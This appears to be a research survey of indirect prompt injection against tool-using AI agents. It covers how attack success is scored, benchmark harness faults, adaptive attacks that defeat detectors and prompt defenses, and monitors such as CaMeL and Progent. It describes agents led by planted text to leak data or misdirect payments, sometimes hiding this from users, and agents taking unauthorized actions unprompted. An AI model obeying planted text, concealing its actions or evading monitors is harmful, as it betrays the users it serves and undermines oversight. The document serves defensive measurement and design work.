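The gap arose because the user's task and the attacker's goal often needed the same tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that a supplier is in the company database, and an attacker plants text telling it to copy out the suppliers' bank details too. An agent that ignores the planted text still has to query the database, so the tool-name rule counts that query as a successful attack.

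The 1.2 percent figure is based on only three successes in 258 runs. The runs consist of 43 attacks, each repeated in six set-ups, four with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two with Llama 3.1 8B. All three successes came from GPT-5.6 Terra and appear to be a single attack that worked with no defense and with two of the three defenses Shaw tried.

### Attacks that never reached the agent

Shaw had first audited an existing benchmark, which the paper does not name. The benchmark's harness, the program that runs the tests, was supposed to place each attack text where the agent would find it, but it did so only when a description of the location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it ran the test without the text and gave no error message. As a result, 39 of the 43 attack texts never reached the agent, yet the harness counted every run as an attack trial. Shaw then rebuilt the harness so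 that it delivered all 43 texts, and used it for the 258 runs.

The audited benchmark reported an attack success rate of 62.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, although the fault should have made models look safer by keeping attacks from arriving. According to Shaw, the agent repeatedly encountered one crude attack text in the default test data, and the tool-name rule counted the agent's ordinary database and email work as successful attacks. In the rebuilt tests, Llama reached the planted text in 41 of 43 runs and never followed it.

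This comparison is weaker evidence than the re-scoring because the attack texts changed along with the scoring. Shaw describes the new texts as subtle and warns that Llama might still follow a cruder one.

A rate of zero can also mean that the agent cannot act. Shaw gave each model ten trivial tool tasks, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed them all because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. No attack that needs a tool call could work on it, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

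### The corrected rule and its results

For each attack, the rebuilt harness stores conditions that name a tool and the values its arguments must contain, such as an email to a particular outside address. Let G(s) be 1 if the executed calls in test s meet the attacker's conditions, and 0 otherwise. Over N attack tests:

attack success rate = (G(1) + G(2) + … + G(N)) / N

A single call must meet all the requirements in a condition, so a legitimate use of the same tool doesn't count. The harness doesn't run a test if there is nowhere to insert the planted text, if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it, or if the attacker's goal needs a tool that doesn't exist.

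Under this rule, one of 43 attacks (2.3 percent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra without a defense, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.1 percent. With one defense, no attacks succeeded, but the interval extends to 8.2 percent, so the test cannot show that the defense helped. Shaw calculated that reliably detecting even a fall from 60 to 35 percent would take 62 attacks per set-up.

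Shaw tested only five tools in a simulated environment and did not adapt the attacks to each defense. Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that seven fixed attack templates together broke 1.5 percent of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, while adaptive attacks broke 97.6 percent of a set of banking cases.

Shaw's harness still scores the user's own task by tool name, counting it as complete if the agent used all the required tools, whatever arguments it gave them. An agent that looked up the wrong supplier would pass, so the completion figures for users' tasks may be too high.

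The gap between the two scoring methods may be much smaller on other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues scored attacks on AgentDojo under a strict rule and a relaxed one that also counted harmful calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. With planted text in its usual form, the relaxed rule raised the attack success rate by at most 5.4 percentage points for any of ten models. It still counted only attempts at the attacker's action, not uses of the same tool for the user's task.

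In a separate test of their own, Zhang and colleagues counted any call to the attacker's tool as a success. That was reasonable in this test because the users only asked questions about a document, which the agent could answer without tools.

### One trace, four verdicts

An invented, harmless example shows how the rules can disagree. A user asks an agent to email a picnic menu to Ana. An experimenter has added a line to the menu file, hoping that the agent will also send the menu to `guest@outside.example`. The target string is an email call with that recipient, the subject "Menu" and the menu as the body. The trace, or record of the run, contains three calls:

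1. The agent opens the menu file.
2. It emails the menu to `ana@office.example` with the subject "Picnic menu".
3. It emails the menu to `guest@outside.example`, again with the subject "Picnic menu", and the mail server delivers it.

A rule that checks only the tool name counts the attack as a success, but it would have done so after the second call, when the agent had only done what the user asked. A rule that checks the recipient argument also counts a success, because of the third call. Exact match counts a failure because the subject should have been "Menu". A check of the actual effect counts a success because the menu is in the outsider's mailbox.

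Exact match undercounts here because the subject line makes no difference to the experimenter's goal. Small changes to the trace produce other disagreements:

| What happened | Tool name | Recipient | Exact string | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent emailed only Ana | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| It also emailed the outsider, with a different subject | Success | Success | Failure | Success |
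| It wrote the target call exactly, but the mail server rejected the message | Success | Success | Success | Failure |

Checking the recipient can also miss a successful attack. If the agent had shared the menu with the outsider through a cloud folder, no email would match, but the outsider would still have the menu. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on strict automatic matching, and that this makes attack success rates too low.

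### State checks, strings and judges

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to scoring actual effects. The contents of its simulated services change as the agent works, and each attack has a function that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, for example by looking for a transfer to the attacker's account. The first version combined 97 user tasks with a set of attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and a later version has 949.

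Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted text might fool it too. They report benign utility, the attack success rate, and utility under attack, which counts an attacked case as a success only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

The three numbers are more informative together. In 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. This makes sense because a weak model may follow the planted text but fail at the attacker's task, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence of good judgment.

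State checks can be too strict when scoring the user's task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's checks failed an agent that had completed the task if anything else had changed. Fixing these checks and the placement of some planted texts raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9 to 72.2 percent. This is partly a disagreement about definitions, since Debenedetti and colleagues deliberately exclude runs with harmful side effects. The same study found a larger problem in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the attack success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.3 percent once the harness stopped forcing the attacker's tool into the test.

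A simpler method is to search the arguments for a particular string. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gave each of 20 scenarios a target such as an email address or file path. An attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the arguments of a tool that takes action. This rule ignores differences in the rest of the call, so it accepts many working outputs. But the action tools included email and web search, so the rule would also count an attack as successful if the agent warned the IT department about the attacker's address or searched the web for its owner.

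Rashidi used the rule to study how the position of planted text affects an attack. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time when the text was in the first tool's output, 20 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and never after that. From the second position onwards, at least 13 of the 20 runs at each position ended before the agent reached the planted text, so the lower rates don't by themselves show that the model became more resistant. Among runs that reached the text, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third, which are too few runs to establish a trend.

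An attacker cares about the overall rate, because planted text has no effect if the model never reads it. To find out whether a model resists planted text, a developer needs the rate among runs in which the model read it.

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to judge each run from its record and the final state of the environment. A run counted as a success if the agent had taken the right action against the right target. The content "does not need to be an exact match", which is a sensible standard for stolen data.

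A judge's errors also accumulate when researchers try many attacks and stop at the first success. If the judge wrongly approves a failed run with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed runs is 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). Lee and colleagues allowed up to 129 runs per case. If the judge's error rate were 1 percent, the chance of at least one false success in 129 failed runs would be about 73 percent. A judge accurate enough to score single runs may therefore be too error-prone to decide when a search has succeeded.

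### Harm after the call, and whether the user can tell

A tool call may run without causing the damage the attacker wanted. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that steer an agent towards a malicious tool. They mainly measured how often the agent called the tool, but also reported a harm completion rate, which measures whether the intended damage followed.

When the tool deleted a local file as soon as the agent called it, the harm completion rate was 100 percent in both a Wikipedia and a Google Maps scenario. When the tool instead returned a security alert meant to make the agent abandon its task, the damage also depended on how the agent reacted, and the rates were 83 and 67 percent.

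Scoring by tool name works fairly well here because the tool itself is malicious. Shaw's database tool is useful, and only its arguments can make a call harmful.

WASP, a benchmark for web agents, distinguishes partial progress toward the attacker's goal from completing it, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026). The distinction is useful when an agent starts the attacker's task but lacks the skill to finish it, since a more capable model might succeed.

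Another difference is whether the user finds out. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, call a successful attack overt if the agent's final answer reveals it and covert if it doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so:

attack success rate = covert success rate + overt success rate

They ran attacks on AgentDojo and had GPT-4o read the final answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, two kinds of attack succeeded at almost the same rate, 32.1 and 32.5 percent, but their covert success rates were 2.6 and 23.8 percent. A user who read the answers could have learned of most successes of the first kind, but only about a quarter of the second. Shaw's one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra was covert, because the agent sent out the data and told the user only that it had finished the requested task.

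Finding out about an attack helps most when the user can undo the damage, as with a changed password but not a leaked document. The overt rate may also overstate how often people would notice an attack. The judge counts an attack as overt if the answer mentions an account number that the attacker introduced, but few customers would recognise that number as wrong.

### When one success is enough

A success rate of 1.2 percent sounds low, but an attacker who wants a company's bank details only has to get them once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

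1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.012, the chance passes one half at 58 attempts. At 100 attempts it is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70 percent.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but an average can hide differences between tasks. Two agents could both obey the attacker in 1.2 percent of attempts on average. If the first has a 1.2 percent chance of obeying on any attempt at any task, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at the same task succeeds is about 70 percent. If the second always obeys in 1.2 percent of tasks and never in the rest, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen task still have only a 1.2 percent chance of producing a success.

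Shaw's results look more like the second agent's, since one attack apparently worked repeatedly and the other 42 never worked. Repeating one of those 42 would probably have been useless, but an attacker who tried all 43 would have found the one that worked.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of attempts to bypass chat models' safety training, handles this by giving each harmful request its own probability of success and assuming independence only between repeated attempts at the same request. It also distinguishes succeeding at least once from succeeding every time. If each attempt at a request has a 50 percent chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97 percent of the time, and all five will succeed 3 percent of the time.

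In some measurements, repeated attempts are close to independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, with 174 prompts, each sampled twice. The most effective type of attack worked about half the time. The estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 99.6 percent, or 93.6 percent if the attacker kept resending the same prompt. Resending the same prompt makes little difference when the starting rate is this high, but it could matter much more when successes are rare.

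Guo and colleagues paid testers to attack GPT-5-Mini, and the results provide a rough check of the formula at a low success rate. With a 1.5 percent success rate and 33 attempts per task, the formula predicts that the testers would break 39 percent of the tasks. They broke 36 percent. The testers could learn from their failures, which should have raised that share, but some tasks were probably harder than others, which would have lowered it. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

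Results were less regular in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which teams attacked an email assistant protected by various defenses. Teams that succeeded had made an average of 89 submissions beforehand against a text classifier and 506 against a language-model judge. For the classifier, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the mean. It would have been about equal to the mean if every submission had the same small chance of success, so the chances must have varied a lot between teams, levels or successive attempts. The averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

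The 70 percent figure is a reason to take a 1.2 percent rate seriously, but it isn't a forecast, because independence is a poor assumption for many attacks on real agents. A hundred suspicious emails to one inbox may alert its owner. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 users of one product, the same model reads every copy, so the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. An attacker who can observe failures and revise the text may do better than the formula predicts.

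### What a report of attack success should disclose

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the evidence often doesn't support published comparisons of attack success rates, because the rates measure different things or measure them badly. For example, three studies score attacks in ways that could give the same agent quite different results. Shaw ran each attack once per set-up, while Zhang and colleagues counted a case as broken if any of seven templates worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports Success@N, the share of cases with at least one success in N separate attempts to optimise and test an attack.

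To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know:

- **The success rule.** This includes the tool, the arguments that had to match, and whether calls that a defense blocked still counted. If a language model was the judge, the report should say how often it disagreed with people.
- **How many attack texts the agent read.** Texts that the harness failed to deliver don't belong in the total.
- **The number of attempts per case, and how the researchers combined them.**
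- **The number of distinct attacks, with a confidence interval.** Shaw's 258 runs contain only 43.
- **What the attacker knew.** A static attack and one adapted to the defense can give very different results.
- **The model version and its instructions.** Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, partly because it often put off payments when details were missing. For their main tests, they told it to act without asking for clarification.
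- **Benign utility.** An agent that does nothing is hard to attack.

Researchers should also keep a trace of every run, with the arguments and results of each call. The benchmark Shaw audited saved only percentages, so nobody could re-score its runs. Shaw's harness saves full traces, but Shaw is withholding the complete attack tests and detailed results until the final paper is public, because others could misuse them. Until then, outsiders can examine the scoring code but can't fully check the 53 misclassified runs.

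## Training and prompting models to ignore injected instructions

An agent has to read outside text to be useful, but it shouldn't follow instructions in that text. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, describes the model's input as the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved data. The model should follow the first two and treat the retrieved data as "inert data".

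Developers can train the model to ignore injected instructions, change the prompt, screen outside text with a detector, or change the software around the model. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes one of the defenses in the FactAuthBench comparison, sorts 13 other defenses into the same four groups. The first three kinds of defense try to keep the model from writing the attacker's tool call, and only a change to the surrounding software can stop a call that the model has already written.

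### Why refusal training misses an account number

Refusal training, which the AdvBench attacks tried to bypass, teaches a model to refuse based on the content of the request or the answer. Content filters check the same content with a separate program.

An account number isn't offensive or dangerous to read, so its content doesn't reveal an attack. Suppose a user asks one agent to pay an account, and an attacker tricks another agent into paying the same account. A filter whose verdict depends only on the account number must return the same verdict both times, so it either blocks the legitimate payment or allows the theft. To tell the two payments apart, a defense needs information about who chose the number.

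It also needs information about how the number will be used. Including the thief's account number in an email summary moves no money, but passing it to a payment tool does. Similarly, a web address may be harmless in a list of references but leak data when the runtime fetches it. A list of known malicious addresses helps a little, but the attacker can register a new one.

Refusal training can fail even for shell commands that look dangerous, because context can hide the danger. In Adversa AI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a destructive command that it had refused to write when asked directly.

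Developers now measure the two abilities separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one set of tests for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful help, and another for injections. One ability can improve while the other declines. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, yet it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic also cautions that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some kinds of malicious instructions.

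### Ranking the sources of instructions

Instruction-priority training instead relies on labels that show where each piece of text came from. System and developer messages rank highest, followed by the user's text and then tool results. Trainers write conversations in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked text. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts.

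Labels that show where text came from suit the problem much better, since the same words can be an instruction in the user's message and only data on a web page. The runtime writes the labels, so someone who controls only the web page shouldn't be able to give its text a more trusted one. A line of ordinary code could rule out obedience to planted text, but the model learns what the labels mean from examples, so training only makes obedience less likely.

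OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while trying to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate tasks. A model that ignored every tool result would resist all injections, but it couldn't do tasks that depend on those results, such as reporting the weather.

On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.99 percent of attempts by users to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79 percent of indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the previous generation, with few failures on direct attacks and more on attacks that arrived through tools and outside content. One likely reason is that a user who tells a model to ignore its developer creates an obvious conflict, while text in a tool result can look like part of the task.

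Ranking instructions also doesn't determine which facts a model should believe. The plumber's altered invoice contains no instructions, so a model could rank every instruction correctly and still pay the thief.

Users sometimes ask an agent to follow text that would normally have the lowest rank, for example by writing "do what Ana asks in her email." The model then has to work out how far that permission extends, including whether it covers a forwarded message at the bottom of Ana's email.

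### Marking outside text in the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its input. The simplest change is to add a warning to ignore commands in outside material. Another is to put delimiters, such as quotation marks, around each tool result to mark where the untrusted text begins and ends. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the request comes last in the input. Paraphrasing rewords the outside text. It targets optimised inputs, which may depend on an exact sequence of tokens, but does little against plausible false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves their meaning.

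These methods are easy to apply, but they rely on the model to follow them. A delimiter is only text in the input, and nothing in the runtime stops the model from acting on the text it encloses. This is consistent with the FactAuthBench results, where marking outside text helped Qwen somewhat but did not help GPT-4o, and with Tenet's false error reports, which succeeded despite a warning in the prompt.

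Prompting helps more when it tells the model how to handle a particular kind of action. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when they must get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. In simulated office work, the policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra. These tests were difficult because of ambiguous instructions, similar resources and complex permissions, so the figures measure how careful the models are more than how well they resist injected instructions. The tests also show that an agent can make unauthorized payments even without an attacker.

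### What detectors look for

A detector reads outside text before the agent does and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. One common kind is a small model trained on examples of injections, which flags text that resembles them. Another is a general language model that answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text contains an injection. A keyword filter looks for suspicious words or phrases. It is one of six defenses that *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) applies to nine open models.

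A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. For a text x of n tokens, perplexity is:

perplexity(x) = p(x)^(−1/n)

Perplexity is 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1, and 1,000 if every token has a probability of 0.001. Gibberish from an automated search tends to score high, so the filter can block it by rejecting anything above a threshold, but a well-written email with a false account number scores about the same as a genuine one.

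Because attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 documents, ten of which contain injections. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless documents will raise about 1,009 alarms, about 1,000 of them false. If each alarm blocks a document, users lose access to about 1,000 harmless documents.

### Eight defenses and attackers who knew about them

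*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against adaptive attacks. Three were detectors (a trained classifier, a language-model judge and a perplexity filter). Four changed the input with warnings, delimiters, sandwiching and paraphrasing. The eighth trained the model further on failed attacks to teach it to ignore planted instructions.

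The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injections against agents, on agents built with two small open models, Vicuna-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Half the cases aimed at direct harm, such as an unwanted financial transaction, and half at stealing data. A direct-harm attack succeeded if the model's output called the attacker's tool. A data-stealing attack succeeded if the agent called one tool to collect the data and another to send it. Success didn't depend on the tools' arguments, so a payment would have counted even if it went to a different recipient from the one the attacker specified.

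With no defense, ordinary planted instructions succeeded in 56 percent of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered the Vicuna figure, and additional training brought it down to 12 percent. Against adaptive attacks, every defense failed in more than 50 percent of cases on both agents. (The Llama agent faced only six of the eight defenses, since delimiters and sandwiching didn't suit its fixed conversation format.)

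The detectors failed most completely. The table gives the share of attacks that each one flagged.

| Detector | Vicuna, ordinary attack | Vicuna, adaptive attack | Llama, ordinary attack | Llama, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 61% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Language-model judge | 34% | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The perplexity filter has zeros because Zhan and colleagues set its threshold just high enough to let all the ordinary attacks through. The filter caught 65 percent of the texts optimised without regard for it, but almost none of those optimised to evade it as well.

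Some of the rise above 50 percent probably came from optimisation itself rather than knowledge of the defense, because the ordinary attacks contained no optimised text. Two other results suggest that knowing the defense also helped. Against the perplexity filter and paraphrasing, optimised texts made without the defense in mind succeeded in 8 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the agent and the defense, while texts adapted to the defense succeeded in 54 to 79 percent. In most cases, the attack made for a defense also worked best against it.

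Zhan and colleagues also recorded how often the agent's reply began with the exact phrase their attack aimed for. This rate was lowest for the attack on the perplexity filter, but that attack still often succeeded because many replies began with slightly different words that led to the same tool. Including those replies raised the rate to 62 percent.

The attacker in this study had full access to the agent's model, the defense and the prompts, which someone attacking a commercial product would not have. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and suggest that a combination might do better. They also didn't measure how the defenses affected ordinary work, which makes some defenses look better than they are. For example, sandwiching looked strong on Vicuna partly because it made the agent produce more unusable replies, which counted as failed attacks.

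### Later adaptive tests

*AutoDojo* (2026) found much the same problem as Zhan and colleagues with a less well-equipped attacker, whose adaptive attack avoids large-scale searches. It tested ten defenses, including changes to the prompt, filters and changes to the surrounding system. On an agent built with GPT-4o-mini, five of them kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attack succeeded more often against all of those five except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. Success also varied a lot between tasks, so a defense with a low average attack success rate may still protect some tasks badly.

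Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks measures only its resistance to those texts. As *AutoPI* argues, a real attacker who sees one text fail will try another, so evaluators should use an attacker with real resources and state how many attempts it gets. *AutoPI* reports how the share of scenarios broken changes with the number of attempts.

### Published rates for recent models

People, as well as programs, can adapt their attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, ran a three-week public contest in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including staff of the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, analyse the contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 41 scenarios covered coding agents, agents that operate a computer, and agents with tools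 for tasks such as email and shopping. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2 percent of attempts. That average combines results from strong and weak models, and from skilled attackers and beginners. It is also lower than the rate of harmful actions, because the concealment rule excludes actions that the agent openly reports, such as a payment that may be impossible to reverse.

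Gray Swan's contests also supply attacks for a benchmark that developers use before a release. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks selected from contests in the first half of 2026 and aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorized transactions. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 percent, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The set of attacks was fixed, so nobody adapted them to Astra.

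OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections gives a much lower failure rate because it counts each query separately. Resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 queries to 1 in 476. OpenAI also ran a test using a simulated message board, where it placed messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these messages in 52 percent of runs, and Astra followed them in none.

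Anthropic's Opus 5 also improved, and Anthropic reports that the model's largest safety gains for agents were in resistance to injection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Opus 5 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios, no attacks succeeded. Opus 5's rate is lower than Astra's 8.5 percent, but this doesn't establish that Opus 5 is safer, because the attacks and safeguards may have differed.

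Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't prove immunity either. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent.

Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card on November 11.

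Public figures for Google's current models are scarcer. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, but if the claim is right, Gemini's perfect scores elsewhere depended on which attacks the testers tried. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an older Gray Swan test recorded attack success rates as high as 92 percent for a group including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7 percent of single attempts and 63 percent of series of 100 attempts.

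The success of an injection can depend as much on the setting as on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Opus 4.6, summarised by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8 percent on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. A company that relied only on the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate its accounting software.

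### Can model resistance be the main protection?

One reason to rely on the model is that these improvements have come quickly. OpenAI cut the success rate of the same Gray Swan attacks by more than two-thirds in one generation. A resistant model also protects every tool it uses, including tools whose developers never thought about security. It can also keep working normally, whereas CaMeL's strict rules stopped agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. If a model can tell a real invoice from a fake one about as well as a careful accountant, such rules may do more harm than good.

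The opposing argument is that no measured rate is a guarantee. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning, according to Superalign, arguing that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions. High scores can also reflect an easy test more than a resistant model. OpenAI retired two of its older injection tests because recent models rarely failed them, while the Gray Swan attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 27 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts.

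Even a low success rate can produce many successful attacks. If planted text reaches 100,000 agents and each has a 0.21 percent chance of obeying it, about 210 will obey on average. Repeated attempts on one victim raise the risk further, though by less than if each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, if the attack never works on some tasks.

The two positions conflict less once you account for the size of the possible loss. Suppose a model follows the injected instructions in 0.2 percent of attacks. For the plumber's $640 invoice, the expected loss is $1.28 per attack, which a small business might reasonably accept. For a $1 million transfer, it is $2,000 per attack, and a single successful attack could close the firm. Better training is worth having in both cases, but the second firm also needs a control outside the model that checks the recipient before any money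 moves.

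## Checking a tool call before it runs

A developer can design such a control for the worst case, in which the model does whatever the attacker wants. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, from November 2026, simulates this case with a model that follows every planted instruction, tries every variant of every attack in the researchers' library, and floods the user with approval requests. The attacker can't alter the user's request, the tools, or the monitor program that checks each call before the runtime executes it.

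### A model that always obeys the attacker

The simulated agent had 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools only read data, while the other seven could do damage, for example by sending email, running shell commands or changing the settings of an industrial machine. The researchers rated the damage from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file and 10 for sending out confidential data. A separate program judged each attack by its effect.

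Researchers compared four monitors. The simplest checked each call against a list of allowed tools. Two others also checked the arguments, and one of these could recognise forbidden values written in unusual ways. The strictest, the task-bound monitor, allowed only the actions that the user's request called for and restricted where confidential data could go.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Severe damage (8 or more) | Average harm |
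|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked outside text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound monitor | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |

The attacks that passed the task-bound monitor used actions the user had allowed. For example, the agent wrote a report the user wanted but put false information in it, or emailed a phishing link to the right person.

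The zero for severe damage partly results from the test's design, because the monitor's permissions matched the judging program's definition of an authorized action. In practice, whoever writes those permissions may leave gaps. When each rule had an 80 percent chance of being present, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62.

The researchers also ran the tasks with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a fixed set of attacks, with 156 runs per model. With the task-bound monitor in place, the smaller model wrote the attacker's call in 64 percent of runs and the larger one in 84 percent. The attacks succeeded in only 2 runs (1.3 percent) with the smaller model and 12 (7.7 percent) with the larger one, all on a single task where the attacker wanted a false statement in a pressure report. If the runs were spread evenly over the tasks, the larger model wrote the false report in every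 run of that task.

The task-bound monitor also helped the smaller model when there was no attack. Without a monitor, the model took unauthorized actions in 40 percent of attack-free runs. The monitor blocked such actions, and task completion rose from 50 to 71 percent.

### CaMeL and one email recipient

The task-bound monitor has to determine what the user's request allows. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this by having a model plan the whole task before any untrusted content reaches that model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains the design and illustrates it with a short plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a company chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3 p.m.

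1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message to it. The model has not seen anything from the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, starts running the program. It fetches the channel's messages and records where they came from.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the messages and returns a single value, an email address. This model has no tools.
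4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record its sources and who may read it. These tags are the address's provenance.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker has posted in the channel. If the attacker tells the agent to forward the user's inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. If the attacker instead gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return it. The program then continues with the wrong recipient, and only the policy can stop it.

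A policy that requires recipient addresses to come from a trusted source would block the false address. It would also block Bob's real address if that came from the same channel. The user could avoid this by typing Bob's address into the request.

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. These figures appear in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), a review of defenses that work outside the model. How many tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its task completion on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

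Nikolaou and colleagues' own system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's program before any tool runs. It works out every path the program could take and tests each one against a set of rules. One of them is:

AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

"AG" means "at every point on every path", so under this rule the program may never send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. Values extracted by the quarantined model have the lowest trust level in CaMeLoT, so Bob's address would break the rule before the agent had read any messages. The privileged model then receives a description of the failing path and can revise the program. CaMeLoT sometimes rejects safe programs because it treats loops in a simplified way.

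Provenance tags can also miss information, because a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step as well as by taking one. Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tags don't cover every such case, and they built an agent framework that does, with a computer-checked proof. Roughly, the proof shows that changing the untrusted inputs can't change any result marked as trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A developer who wants to trust an outside value anyway has to write an explicit override, which a reviewer can find and question. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against their agent, which completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off.

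### Progent's rules on tools and arguments

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks each tool call against a list of rules before it runs. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that meet them. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

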